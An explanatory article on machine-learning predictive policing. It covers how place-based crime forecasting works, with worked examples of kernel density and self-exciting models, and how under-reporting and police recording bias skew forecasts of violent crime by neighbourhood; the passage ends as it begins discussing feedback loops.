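# Predictive policing with machine learning: spatial bias, feedback loops and the risks of forecasting violent crime by neighbourhood

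## How police forecast where crime will happen

Predictive policing uses statistical models to decide where, or towards whom, police should direct their attention before a crime takes place. Place-based forecasting estimates where and when crime will occur, usually as a map highlighting a few small areas, and commanders send patrols to those areas. It relies on a pattern criminologists have known about for decades, that a small number of street corners and blocks account for a large share of the incidents police record. Supporters see the forecasts as a way for short-staffed departments to put officers where they can prevent the most harm. Critics object that the models draw on police records, which reflect past policing as well as past crime, and that the resulting patrols fall hardest on poor and minority neighbourhoods.

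Person-based forecasting estimates who will commit a crime or fall victim to one. The best-known American example is the Strategic Subject List, which Chicago's police ran from 2012 to 2019. It scored residents from 0 to 500 on how likely they were to be involved in violence, as shooter or victim. By 2016, more than 280,000 people had scores high enough to draw the department's attention, according to *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, a review by the R Street Institute, a US think tank. The approach is still in use. In September 2026 the news site 404 Media found that the US Border Patrol runs units that analyse Americans' financial activity and pass the results to local police, who then pull over drivers not suspected of a specific crime. Techdirt's *Predictive policing* pages also covered the story. Place-based models forecast crime for squares on a map and don't need names, but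 people who live in or walk through those squares will still encounter the extra patrols.

### From hot spot maps to patrol software

Police marked crimes with pins on wall maps long before they had software, and the first computer methods did much the same thing faster. An analyst plotted recent incidents, looked for hot spots (small areas with many more crimes than their surroundings) and recommended them for patrol. Criminologists call this strategy hot spots policing. It assumes that places with recent crime will continue to have it because whatever attracted offenders is still there.

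The term "predictive policing" became popular in the late 2000s, when William Bratton, then chief of the Los Angeles Police Department, began working with federal officials on forecasting crime from data. In 2009 the National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Department of Justice, funded seven agencies to develop predictive models. In 2011 it backed working programmes in Chicago and in Shreveport, Louisiana, where police built their own statistical model. The RAND Corporation evaluated both programmes. In 2013 RAND published a guide that divided predictive policing into four kinds of prediction: where and when crimes will occur, who will offend, who will become a victim, and who committed a past crime. As R Street Institute points out, the last is an aid to investigation rather than a prediction.

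PredPol made the idea famous. It grew out of a collaboration around 2010 between the Los Angeles police and the University of California, Los Angeles, and two of the academics involved, George Mohler and Jeffrey Brantingham, founded a company to sell it. Its first field test was in Santa Cruz, California. According to an account reproduced by Innovations for Poverty Action, the program flagged ten areas there every day, each 150 metres square, for each of three offences (residential burglary, burglary from cars and car theft), and recalculated the probabilities every night from new data. The method's early reputation therefore came from property crimes, which are much more frequent than shootings or serious assaults and which victims have an insurance reason to report.

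PredPol became the most widely used predictive policing software in the United States. In 2019 the company said about 60 police departments used it, most of them mid-sized, with 100 to 200 officers. Some customers had already left by then. Mountain View in California had paid over $60,000 in total from 2013 to 2018, and the city of Hagerstown in Maryland had paid $15,000 a year until 2018. The Los Angeles Police Department dropped it in 2020, after the department's inspector general found too little data to tell whether it reduced crime. The company renamed itself Geolitica, and in 2023 a larger firm, SoundThinking, began to absorb its engineers, patents and customers.

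SoundThinking, formerly ShotSpotter, earns most of its money from microphones that detect gunfire. As of 2026, it also sells a forecasting product called ResourceRouter. SoundThinking's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists it among the six tools of the company's platform and describes software that directs officers to a location within their beat and uses a timer to keep them there for a short period, often 15 minutes. The company had about 319 customers across all its products at the end of 2025 but did not publish a separate figure for ResourceRouter. In a press release, SoundThinking (2025) said that the product's customer base had more than doubled during 2024, again without giving the number. Chief executive Ralph Clark built his April 2026 letter to shareholders around four other product lines and did not mention ResourceRouter. It therefore seems to be a minor part of the business.

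The company quotes police chiefs who use its software in South Bend and East Chicago, both in Indiana. The *Rocky Mount Police Department* entry in Atlas of Surveillance, an open register of police technology, records another user in North Carolina. East Chicago's chief, Jose Rivera, said his department bought the software to help fill the gap left by losing 45 percent of its staff.

SoundThinking advertises ResourceRouter on its product page as providing daily "patrol location forecasts" for serious crime across a whole jurisdiction, which is place-based forecasting by any ordinary definition. In marketing material, however, SoundThinking (2024) distinguished the product from "traditional predictive policing models" and their biases. R Street Institute describes a similar shift across the industry, in which standalone prediction products have mostly receded while companies continue to include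 prediction in larger packages marketed as "data fusion" or "real-time intelligence". This makes it difficult to count the departments that use predictive policing, because a department may buy forecasts as part of a product that isn't called that.

The situation in Britain is unclear for a similar reason. Open Rights Group, the campaign group behind the *Safety Not Surveillance Bristol Townhall*, a public meeting in October 2026, says that Avon and Somerset Police use "crime-predicting" technologies, which could mean forecasts about places, people or both. It also points to the Home Office's plan, announced in January 2026, to invest £115 million in PoliceAI, a programme to speed the spread of AI tools across all 43 forces in England and Wales.

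### From the grid to the patrol

Forecasting systems all turn a department's records into patrol routes in much the same way. Analysts first divide the territory into a grid of cells, usually squares and sometimes hexagons. The territory may be one city or, as with the British knife crime map, a much larger area. PredPol's squares measured about 500 feet (150 metres) on each side, so a city of 100 square kilometres would have about 4,400 of them. Small cells let commanders send officers to a particular block, but each cell contains few past incidents, so its estimate is less reliable than a larger cell's would be.

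Each forecast also has a time window, the period it covers. The best-documented example is the trial that Mohler, Short and colleagues ran with police in Los Angeles and in Kent, England, reported in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (2015). According to CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's register of evaluated programmes, the software in Los Angeles set its forecasts at 5 a.m. for two twelve-hour shifts, the first beginning at 6 a.m. The Foothill division instead used a single 24-hour period beginning at 4 p.m.

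The label is the outcome the model predicts, for example whether police record an assault in a given cell during a given shift. Choosing it is as much a policy decision as a statistical one. If a department asks for forecasts of all crime together, the map will mostly reflect theft, because theft is so common. SoundThinking's *ResourceRouter* page describes a separate risk model for each type of crime, including gunfire, homicide, aggravated assault, robbery, burglary and theft. The company leaves out misdemeanours and nuisance offences because, it says, their numbers depend heavily on where police already are. Even with separate models, each agency has to decide for itself how many likely car thefts should outweigh one likely shooting when there is a single patrol car to send, because no algorithm can settle that question.

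The model calculates its forecast from inputs, which include at least the date, place and type of past incidents. The Los Angeles model used the most recent 365 days of data in the department's live records system, according to *Micro Places*, a research summary from the Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy at George Mason University. Other systems add facts about the place, such as bars and bus stops, or about the time, such as weather and public holidays.

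The model uses the inputs to compute a score for every cell, and the software ranks the cells and keeps only those with the highest scores. In the Los Angeles trial, it kept twenty cells a day. In the imaginary city of 4,400 cells, twenty would cover less than half of one percent of the area. The cutoff depends on the number of patrols available, not on the level of danger. The twenty-first cell is left off the list even if its score is almost the same as the twentieth's, and the list still includes twenty cells on a quiet day.

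The last step is getting the forecast to officers. Before each shift, patrol commanders in the trial logged on to a web page and printed a report to hand out, with a map of the chosen squares and a list of the nearest cross-streets. On control days, a crime analyst used judgement to choose the same number of squares, identical in size and appearance to the computer's. ResourceRouter shows assignments on a screen instead of a printout, and SoundThinking states that it limits both how long an officer stays and how often assignments return to the same location. Because such limits change the list after the model has scored each location, two departments with the same scores can patrol quite differently.

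### Smoothing past incidents into a map

The differences between forecasting methods lie almost entirely in how they compute the score. The simplest method in wide use is kernel density estimation (KDE), a way of smoothing past incidents into a map of crime density. Picture a small mound of sand on the map at the location of each recorded assault. Where several assaults lie close together the mounds overlap and pile up, and the height of the sand at any point is the estimated density there. In symbols, for n incidents,

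density at a point = (1 / nh²) × sum over incidents of K(distance to the incident / h)

where K, the kernel, gives the shape of the mound and h, the bandwidth, gives its width. With the common bell-shaped kernel and a bandwidth of 200 metres, an assault 200 metres away counts for 61 percent as much as one on the spot. At 400 metres the figure is 14 percent, and at 600 metres about 1 percent.

The map depends on the bandwidth the analyst chooses. A narrow bandwidth produces a spike over each past incident and almost nothing in between, while a wide one spreads the risk over whole districts. Violent crimes are sparse, so mapping them requires either a wide bandwidth or data from a long period.

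The KDE formula does not include time, so an assault eleven months ago raises the density as much as one last night. Analysts can control this only by choosing how far back the records go. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, a simulation with crime records from Baltimore, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) ran KDE with one month of records and with a full year. They regard the one-month version as closer to ordinary hot spots policing, and they included the one-year version so that KDE and the PredPol model would have the same amount of data. The one-month map responds faster to new clusters than the one-year map, but it is also more affected by chance because it uses fewer incidents.

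### Crimes as aftershocks

The PredPol model was meant to account for long-term crime patterns while responding quickly to new crimes. Mohler and his co-authors took it from seismology, where it is called the epidemic-type aftershock sequence (ETAS) model. Geological strain produces a steady background of earthquakes, and each earthquake makes others nearby more likely, an effect that fades over time. Burglary has a similar pattern, which criminologists call near-repeat victimisation. A burglar who has found one house easy to enter may return to it or try neighbouring houses within days. For shootings, the usual explanation of the pattern is retaliation.

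A self-exciting model puts this into a formula. Each recorded crime temporarily raises the predicted rate of further crime in the same place. In a simple version the rate for a cell is

rate = background + sum over past incidents of θω·exp(−ω × days since the incident)

The background is the cell's own long-term level, in incidents per day. The other two quantities apply to the whole city. θ (theta) is the average number of further incidents that one incident directly triggers, so θ = 0.3 means ten assaults directly trigger three more on average. ω (omega) sets how fast the effect fades. With ω = 0.2 per day, the average delay between an incident and one it triggers is five days, and the extra risk halves about every three and a half days.

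In an example with θ = 0.3 and ω = 0.2, one patrol is available for two cells, P and Q. The rates are far higher than in most real cells, to make the arithmetic easier to follow. Cell P has a background rate of 0.05 assaults a day and had assaults 2 and 10 days ago. Since θω is 0.06, the assault 2 days ago adds 0.06 × exp(−0.4), or about 0.040, and the one 10 days ago adds 0.06 × exp(−2), or about 0.008. This brings P's rate to about 0.098 a day. Cell Q has a higher background rate, 0.08, but no recent incident, so its rate stays at 0.08 and the patrol goes to P.

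The lead does not last. If neither cell records another assault, the forecast develops as follows.

| Day | Rate in P | Rate in Q | Patrol goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.098 | 0.080 | P |
| Tomorrow | 0.090 | 0.080 | P |
| In two days | 0.082 | 0.080 | P |
| In three days | 0.077 | 0.080 | Q |

With a density map based on a long history, the patrol would have gone to Q throughout. In the self-exciting model, a cell's long-run rate, including triggered incidents, equals its background rate divided by 1 − θ, or roughly 42 assaults a year in Q and 26 in P. The model ranks P above Q for a few days only because of recent incidents in P. Whether that temporary ranking is useful depends on how strongly recent violence predicts further violence in that city.

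Even in P, which gets the patrol, an assault on a given day is unlikely. A rate of 0.098 a day means P has about a 9 percent chance of recording at least one assault that day, compared with about 8 percent for Q. Officers who spend the shift in P will most probably find nothing, and patrolling Q would have been nearly as useful. The forecast ranks places, and the gaps between neighbouring ranks can be very small.

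The software has to estimate θ, ω and each background rate from police records, which don't show whether a crime was a background event or an aftershock. It uses the expectation-maximisation algorithm, which assigns a probability to each possibility. Suppose an assault occurs in P today. Under the current parameters, the background contributes 0.05 of the total rate of 0.098, so the algorithm gives the assault a 51 percent probability of being a background event, a 41 percent probability of being triggered by the assault 2 days ago and an 8 percent probability of being triggered by the one 10 days ago. It calculates these probabilities for every incident in the city, uses them to re-estimate the parameters, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

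"Triggering" here is a statistical pattern and need not be causal. If a new nightclub opens and five fights break out within a fortnight, the model will attribute some of the later fights to earlier ones, even though the nightclub caused all five. The forecast may still be useful because the risk near the club has risen, but a high θ does not prove retaliation.

This model is also close to the older maps. When θ is zero, only the background remains, so the model simply counts the recorded incidents in each cell and takes the average. When θ is small, the ranking changes little from day to day, and the same chronic hot spots fill most of the list.

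### Classifiers with many inputs

KDE and the self-exciting model use only past incidents, while machine-learning classifiers can use any data that can be linked to a cell. The modeller builds a table with one row for every cell in every period. For the city of 4,400 cells, a year of daily forecasts produces about 1.6 million rows. Each row contains the inputs (assaults in the past week, month and year, assaults in adjacent cells, distance to the nearest bar, day of the week, temperature) and a label, which is 1 if police recorded an assault there that day and 0 if they did not. Nearly all the labels are 0. A fitting procedure then searches for the rule that best separates the ones from the zeros. For a new day, the rule turns each cell's inputs into a probability that police will record an assault there.

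The rule can be a logistic regression, which gives each input a weight and adds up the results, or a combination of hundreds of small decision trees. Tree methods can capture interactions, so that a bar next door raises the score sharply on a Saturday night but hardly at all on a Tuesday morning. The basic self-exciting formula cannot do this. ResourceRouter appears to use a method of this kind. SoundThinking says the product uses machine learning and supplements crime data with the season, time of day, holidays, upcoming events, weather and the locations of liquor outlets, while excluding arrests, social media and personal data. The company does not publicly name the algorithm, so outsiders cannot check how much the extra inputs contribute beyond the crime history.

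Risk terrain modelling is a related but more transparent method. Analysts map features that tend to attract crime, such as bus stops, liquor stores and vacant buildings, and score each place by the features around it. R Street Institute sees two strengths in the method. It can flag a location before police have recorded any crime there, and it shows which features raise the score, so a department that learns that vacant buildings drive the risk can ask the city to board them up. The method still depends partly on crime records, because analysts choose and weight the features by comparing them with where recorded crime has occurred.

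Researchers have also tried neural networks. A convolutional network treats the grid as an image, with each cell as a pixel, so it can detect spatial patterns that span several cells. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) processes past periods in order and carries a running summary forward. The results that Semsar and colleagues review give little reason to expect a large improvement. Vivek and Prathap compared methods for predicting crime counts with the help of Twitter posts, and the LSTM performed worst, while ARIMA, a time-series method from the 1970s, performed best. Semsar and colleagues think this was probably because there was too little training data. Positive examples are even scarcer for violent crime in small cells. Another team reported about 97 percent accuracy for a network that combined both designs, but it classified tweets by whether they indicated a crime, which is much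 easier than predicting the block where the next assault will happen.

Reinforcement learning can be used to plan patrols instead of producing a ranked list. One design represents the city as a network of roads, each with a length and a crime risk. A simulated patrol earns a reward for covering risky roads, but a smaller one each time it returns to the same road. After many simulated shifts, the program settles on a route. Other versions reward the patrol for being present when a crime occurs or for responding quickly to calls.

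### Records in, records out

Despite this range of methods, many of the tools police departments use are simple maps of past crime, and the more elaborate ones often produce much the same list of places. R Street Institute, which is broadly sympathetic to the technology, concludes that where place-based prediction has worked, it has mostly reproduced hot spots policing, and that it is hard to isolate what the algorithm adds to "a well-drawn pin map". Police in Rio Rancho, New Mexico, decided that the software gave them little information they did not already have. This is to be expected if chronic hot spots dominate the ranking, since officers who work a district every day can usually name them.

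All of these methods rely on records of crime, not direct observation of it. The records supply both the past incidents used as inputs and the labels used to fit and test the model. Semsar and colleagues caution that their data, which cover 207,447 crimes in Baltimore from 2019 to 2022, include only crimes that became known to the police. An assault that nobody reported and no officer came across is missing from both the inputs and the labels.

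A single missing record can change where a patrol goes. If the victim of the assault in cell P two days ago had not called the police, P's rate would be 0.05 + 0.008, or 0.058 a day, which is below Q's 0.08. The patrol would go to Q, even though the violence in P would have been the same.

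## The gap between recorded crime and crime that happens

Police in the United States never learn of about half of violent crime, so it never enters the records that forecasting models use. Tapp and Coen (2025), in *Criminal Victimization, 2024*, estimate that police learned of 48 percent of violent crimes. Their figures come from the National Crime Victimization Survey, in which the government asks a large sample of residents which crimes they have suffered and whether the police found out.

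Unrecorded violence distorts a forecast's ranking of neighbourhoods when some neighbourhoods have a larger share of their incidents missing than others. These differences can arise at every step between the incident and the database. If every neighbourhood lost the same share, the ranking would stay much the same, even with half the violence missing.

### From the incident to the record

*The Logic of Data Bias and Its Impact on Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2018), by PredPol co-founder Jeffrey Brantingham, describes four ways police can learn of a crime. In the case of an aggravated assault, the victim or a bystander may call the police. An officer may see the assault happen, or may later find signs of it, such as a wounded person or an abandoned weapon. Police may also find a weapon during a separate event, such as a street search, and detectives may link it to the attack. A call produces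 a reported incident, and the other three routes produce discovered incidents.

Police rarely discover crimes with a victim themselves. In the Crime Survey for England and Wales of 2011/12, police had witnessed 2.3 percent of the crimes they knew about and discovered another 2.2 percent in some other way, according to Buil-Gil, Moretti and Langton (2021) in *The accuracy of crime statistics*. Discovered incidents matter out of proportion to their number, because they depend on patrols. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) point out in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* that the forecast determines where officers are, and so where they can discover incidents.

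A call to the police is recorded as a crime only if the officer who answers it decides that a crime took place. The officer also decides which crime to record. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) cites research from Kensington which found that police tended to accept complaints from middle-class residents and reject those from white working-class residents, while people in racially mixed communities were less willing to complain at all. A street where police reject complaints looks the same on a crime map as a street where nobody complains.

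Classification can also remove an incident from the forecast. American police distinguish aggravated assault, which usually involves a weapon or a serious injury, from simple assault. If an officer records an attack with a bottle as a simple assault, it is left out of the data for a model trained on aggravated assaults. Some departments have an incentive to do this. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) mentions documented cases of police discouraging victims from filing complaints to keep the figures for serious crime down. In Britain, police-recorded crime statistics lost their official "National Statistics" label in 2014 because of doubts about the reliability of police recording.

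Finally, the record must include a location. Brantingham gives an example in which a caller reports a robbery at 1249 South Grand Avenue in Los Angeles, and the officers who arrive find that it happened at 1251. An error of a few metres matters only near the edge of a cell, but an incident without a usable address cannot be mapped. Missing addresses seem to be a small problem. When Buil-Gil and his co-authors tried to map 87,457 crimes from Greater Manchester Police records, they could not place 642 of them, or less than 1 percent.

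### Drug offences and the Oakland study

Drug possession has no victim to call the police, so police records of it depend heavily on where officers look. Kristian Lum and William Isaac of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG) chose drug crimes for *To predict and serve?* (2016), the best-known study of bias in predictive policing, because public health surveys measure drug use independently of the police. They compared police records from Oakland, California, with an estimate of drug use based on such a survey.

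They started with a synthetic population, a set of imaginary residents with the same demographic make-up as the real city. They used the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health to estimate how many drug users lived in each square of a grid. The estimated rate of use was fairly uniform, so the map of users mostly followed population density. Police drug arrests in 2010, however, clustered in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, where residents were largely non-white and low-income. These two areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as areas outside the clusters.

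Lum and Isaac next ran PredPol's published algorithm on the drug records for every day of 2011 and counted how often it flagged each square. If police had followed the forecasts, they would have targeted black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, even though estimated drug use was roughly equal across races. In a further simulation, Lum and Isaac assumed that patrols would increase the crimes observed in each targeted square by 20 percent, and fed the enlarged records back into the model. The gap between the predicted rate in targeted squares and the rate elsewhere kept growing. The 20 percent increase was not measured, so the simulation shows what would happen if patrols had that effect.

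In Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, PredPol's Brian MacDonald responded that the company does not forecast drug crimes because they "can be selectively enforced in different neighborhoods or by different officers". Other critics objected that people do not always take drugs at home, so a map of where users live is a poor guide to where drug crime happens. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replied that about 65 percent of the recorded incidents were for possession, and that research finds most drug use takes place indoors, in homes or at social venues. She also clarified that the data included crime reports that had not led to an arrest. The forecasts were never tested in Oakland. The city had budgeted $158,400 over two years for PredPol, but the police reportedly cancelled the contract after an internal committee found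 no credible evidence that it reduced crime, according to The Appeal's *Setting the record straight on predictive policing and race*.

Lum replied more broadly that the argument does not depend on drugs, because any model trained on uneven records will reproduce the unevenness. That is correct, but the damage depends on how uneven the records are. A 200-fold difference between neighbourhoods is possible when nearly every record begins with an officer's decision to search or arrest someone. Police hear about most serious assaults from the public, so a difference that large would be very unlikely unless residents of some neighbourhoods almost never called.

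### Who reports assaults and robberies

The victim survey gives a rough idea of how much violence American police hear about. Akpinar and colleagues quote the 2018 figures, and the later ones come from Tapp and Coen.

| Offence | Reported to police, 2018 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 63% | 42% | 73% |
| Aggravated assault | 61% | 57% | 69% |
| Simple assault | 38% | 41% | 40% |
| Rape or sexual assault | 25% | 46% | 24% |

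The share of robberies reported to police rose by 31 percentage points in a single year. Tapp and Coen report that the rise is statistically significant, but victims' reporting habits probably didn't change that quickly. The 2024 estimates are also less precise than usual, because half the survey's sample received a new questionnaire and the published figures use only the other half. In all three years, police heard about well over half of aggravated assaults but only about 40 percent of simple assaults.

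The reasons victims say they don't report crimes include fearing reprisal, thinking the matter private or too trivial, and believing that the police could not or would not help. Research that Akpinar and colleagues review finds that a report is more likely if the victim is older or a woman, if a third party is present, or if the attacker had a weapon or caused an injury.

The evidence on race and income does not support the assumption that poor or minority neighbourhoods always under-report serious violence. Xie and Lauritsen found that police learned of 44 percent of assaults in which both attacker and victim were black, against 25 to 33 percent for other racial pairings. Another study linked neighbourhood disadvantage to lower reporting of simple assaults but not of robberies or aggravated assaults. Brantingham notes that white Americans leave more crime unreported than black or Hispanic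 Americans do.

Reporting can also change quickly. In Milwaukee, residents became far less likely to call the police after news broke of officers' violence against an unarmed black man, and the drop was especially large in black neighbourhoods. In a forecasting model, the fall in calls would have counted as a fall in crime.

### When reporting rates differ

Suppose two areas each have 100 assaults a year. Residents report 60 percent of them in the first area and 40 percent in the second, so the police have 60 records from one and 40 from the other. A model trained on these records ranks the first area higher. If commanders have only one patrol to send, they send it there every time. If they divide ten officers in proportion to recorded crime, they send six to the first area and four to the second, although the two are equally violent. Assaults in the second area would have to rise to 150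 before its records matched those of the first.

In the earlier example of cells P and Q, a single unreported assault changed the patrol's destination for a few days. Here the error persists however many years of data are collected. It also leaves residents of the second area under-protected, whereas most criticism of predictive policing concerns neighbourhoods that get too many patrols. If these residents call less because they have given up on the police, the forecast for their area falls, which gives them more reason not to call.

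Akpinar and colleagues tested how large this effect could be in Bogotá, Colombia. They used a survey of about 10,000 residents by the city's chamber of commerce, covering the first half of 2014. Across 19 districts, the share of residents who had been victims of a crime ranged from 5 to 18 percent, and the share of victims who had reported it ranged from 13 to 33 percent. They simulated six years of crime that matched each district's victimisation rate, then deleted incidents at random until only the reported share remained.

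They trained one self-exciting model on all the simulated crimes and another on only the reported ones. On each of 189 days, each model picked the 50 one-kilometre squares with the highest forecasts, which covered about 5.7 percent of the city. They repeated the exercise 50 times. Because they had generated the crimes with nearly the same kind of model they were testing, any large difference between the two forecasts had to come from the missing reports.

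The model with full data chose about the right number of hot spots in every district, but the model with reported crime did not. In Usaquén, which had the lowest reporting rate (13 percent), it picked only about a fifth as many hot spots as there really were. In Kennedy, where victims reported 28 percent of crimes, it picked 26 percent too many, or about three extra cells a day. The minimum amount of crime a cell needed to be picked was on average 2.7 times as high in the district of Rafael Uribe Uribe as in Kennedy. A simple moving average of past counts gave similar results, so the choice of algorithm did not cause these errors.

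The errors did not follow a consistent pattern by class. Usaquén is one of Bogotá's wealthiest districts, while the areas with too many predicted hot spots included middle-class Antonio Nariño and working-class Kennedy. This may not be true elsewhere. The survey covered crime in general and recorded where victims lived, which is not always where the crime happened. The simulation left out any effect of patrols on crime or on people's willingness to report it.

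The highest reporting rate in Bogotá was about 2.5 times the lowest, a modest distortion compared with Oakland, where drug arrest counts differed by a factor of about 200. Reporting bias for serious violence is therefore likely to be much smaller than the Oakland study suggests, and it can run in either direction. A factor of 2.5 is still more than enough to reorder a list on which the twentieth and twenty-first cells have almost the same score.

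One remedy is to divide each forecast by the local reporting rate, which restores both totals to 100 in the two-area example. When Akpinar and colleagues tried this with the Bogotá rates, the model predicted about the right number of hot spots in most districts but often put them in the wrong cells. With a reporting rate of 13 percent, the correction makes every reported crime count for nearly eight, so a cell where a few victims happened to call looks very dangerous, while a cell where none called still scores low. A better correction would need a reporting rate for every cell, which no city has.

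### Records that officers distort

Brantingham argues that racial bias among police officers can also distort crime records, in two opposite directions. When officers meet a victim from a group they are biased against, they may play the crime down or discourage a report, which lowers the forecast for that place. When they meet a suspect from the same group, they may record a more serious offence, which raises the forecast. Because police learn of most crimes from the public, Brantingham expects the first error to be much more common, which would lead to too little policing where these victims live. This is a hypothesis, and Brantingham acknowledges that precise numbers are hard to find.

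Brantingham used a self-exciting model to simulate crime at a single location and test how much downgrading and upgrading crimes affects the model's estimates. The test data contained 620 crimes. To imitate downgrading, Brantingham deleted between 2 and 20 percent of them at random and estimated the model again. The estimated background rate fell steadily, but most estimates stayed within the range from five unbiased simulations unless the deletions reached about 20 percent. Adding crimes to imitate upgrading had a noticeable effect once the additions exceeded about 5 percent. Brantingham concluded that smaller biases would be difficult to distinguish from the natural variation in crime.

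An error that is hard to detect can still do harm if it keeps affecting the same place. Natural variation raises the score of one place this month and another the next, but officers who downgrade a tenth of the assaults in one neighbourhood lower its score all year round. Brantingham accepts that a little downgrading could push a location near the cutoff off the list, while one at the top would probably keep its place. The simulation also deleted crimes evenly over time, and its simulated location had about 1.25 crimes a day, far more than the number of assaults in almost any real cell. It is weak evidence of how rankings would change across a city where bias is concentrated in certain districts.

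Police misconduct can make crime records misleading as well as incomplete. *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (Richardson, Schultz and Crawford, 2019) examines police departments that built or bought predictive systems after documented periods of racially biased and sometimes unlawful policing. The abuses include false reports, planted evidence and unconstitutional searches, all of which affect the data. Most of the paper's cases concern forecasts about people. The main place-based example is Maricopa County, Arizona, which has a documented history of biased policing of Latino residents and where police in the city of Mesa used PredPol. Outsiders do not know exactly which records went into the system, so the case shows a risk rather than a proven effect on patrols.

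How much this matters for violent crime depends on the type of abuse. Unlawful searches and planted evidence mainly distort records of drug and weapon offences, and a department can leave those offences out of its model, as PredPol says it does with drugs. Discouraging victims from filing complaints directly affects records of assault and robbery, and a department cannot fix that by excluding data because the missing complaints were never recorded.

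### Errors in small areas

Even if neither police nor residents are biased, crime counts are less reliable for small areas than for large ones. Buil-Gil and his co-authors measured this by simulating Manchester, England. They created 503,127 artificial residents whose characteristics matched the 2011 census for each part of the city. They then used a national crime survey to estimate which crimes each resident suffered and which of those the police learned about.

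Police did not know about 62 percent of the simulated crimes. This share varied little between the city's 32 wards, from 61 to 64 percent, but it ranged from 49 to 74 percent among the 1,530 output areas, which have about 125 households each. For violent crime alone, the range across output areas was 29 to 100 percent, so in at least one area police knew about none of the violent crimes that took place.

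Most of this variation seems to be chance. An average output area in the simulation had about 296 crimes. If every crime in the city had been equally likely to reach the police, chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 2.8 percentage points between areas of that size, compared with 3.3 in the simulation. The researchers predicted reporting from traits such as age, sex, education and local deprivation, but did not include trust in the police, so systematic differences may be larger between real neighbourhoods than between simulated ones. A department can reduce chance errors by using larger cells or more years of data, but systematic differences in reporting would remain.

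Zeng, Moretti and Buil-Gil (2021) warn Greater Manchester Police, which had recently reformed its recording system after criticism, that better recording does not help with crimes that nobody reports. They also warn that targeting small areas with many recorded crimes could favour places where residents are more willing to call the police.

### Shootings and homicides

Police records are most complete for the most serious violence. A killing usually leaves a body, and doctors or coroners certify the death independently of the police. Most American states require hospitals to report gunshot wounds, so police tend to learn of a shooting even if the victim refuses to talk. Some killings still go unrecorded, such as murders that look like accidents or those where the body is never found, but these are too few to change a city's crime map much.

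The victim survey cannot be used to check this because it relies on interviews and so leaves out homicide. It found that 75 percent of nonfatal gun crimes were reported to the police in 2024, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Key Findings from the 2024 NCVS*. That figure includes threats at gunpoint, which leave no wound for a hospital to report, so the share is probably higher for people who were shot.

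A department that wanted the least biased records could therefore train its model on shootings and homicides alone, but these are so rare that most cells would have none in a typical year. Adding assaults and robberies gives the model more data but brings back the differences in reporting.

### Measuring violence without police records

Victim surveys are the main check on police figures because they also count crimes that nobody reported to the police, but their results depend on how interviewers ask the questions. Truman and Tapp (2026) report in *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025* that, for 2024, the old American questionnaire gave 23.3 violent crimes per 1,000 people aged 12 or older and the redesigned one gave 28.7. The difference came from simple assault and from rape and sexual assault. Both versions gave similar rates for robbery and aggravated assault, which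 suggests the survey measures those offences more consistently.

Surveys and police records can also disagree about trends. According to the survey's preliminary results, violent crime other than simple assault fell by 25 percent in 2025. The FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026), which draws on police records, reports a 9.3 percent fall in violent crime. Only the FBI counts homicides, but they are far too rare to explain the difference. Sampling error in the survey or a change in how often victims called the police could account for some of it.

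The biggest weakness of surveys for checking a forecast is that they interview too few people. To verify the 40 percent reporting rate in the second area of the earlier example, a city would have to interview some 2,600 residents to learn of about 50 assaults, given the national rate of about 19 assaults per 1,000 people a year. The estimated reporting rate would still have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, so the 40 recorded assaults could correspond to anything from 75 to 150 real ones. It would be impossible to repeat this for thousands of cells.

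Many surveys record where victims live instead of where the crime took place. *Estimating Crime in Place*, by Cernat, Buil-Gil and colleagues, examines a Barcelona survey that asked for both. Across the city's 73 neighbourhoods, the crime locations that victims gave had a very similar distribution to those in police records. This is good evidence that police records can give a fair picture of crime by neighbourhood, but it does not show that they can do so for cells 150 metres wide.

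Another approach is to look for anomalies within the police records. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) matches each region with others that have similar crime records and flags regions whose reporting patterns differ from those of their peers. The method can help an analyst choose which regions to investigate, but it does not estimate how much crime is missing from the records, and it could overlook a group of similar regions that all under-report to the same degree.

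Hospitals can count violence whether or not anyone calls the police. Under the Cardiff model, which began in Wales, emergency department staff ask assault patients where and when the attack happened and what weapon the attacker used. The hospital removes the patients' names and shares the answers with the police and the local council. The data can reveal a violent street or bar missing from police records. They exclude robberies without injury and cover only people who were hurt badly enough to seek treatment and were willing to say what had happened. Some patients also cannot name the place where they were attacked.

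Gunshot sensors like SoundThinking's estimate where a shot came from by comparing when the sound reaches each microphone. They pick up gunfire that no one reports, including shots that miss. Fireworks or a backfiring car can set off false alerts, and the sensors may fail to detect shots fired indoors. Cities usually install them only in districts where police already know of many shootings. A model trained on the alerts would show no gunfire in the rest of the city, however much there was.

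## Feedback loops between patrols and crime data

The gaps in crime records described so far would exist even if no department used forecasts. A feedback loop adds another problem because the forecast changes the records. Commanders send patrols where the forecast is high, officers there record incidents that would otherwise have gone unrecorded, and the extra records raise the next forecast for the same place. Critics fear that a small initial error could grow until patrol locations have little to do with where crime occurs.

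### What counts as a feedback loop

According to Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, a forecasting system has a feedback loop only if its new input data depend on decisions that followed from its earlier forecasts. If the data would have been the same whatever the police decided, the system is what engineers call an "open-loop system with memory". Its errors can last for years, but its own forecasts do not cause them.

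In the earlier example, two equally violent areas had reporting rates of 60 and 40 percent. If patrols do not affect which assaults enter the records, there is no feedback loop, and the bias stays the same size from year to year wherever police patrol.

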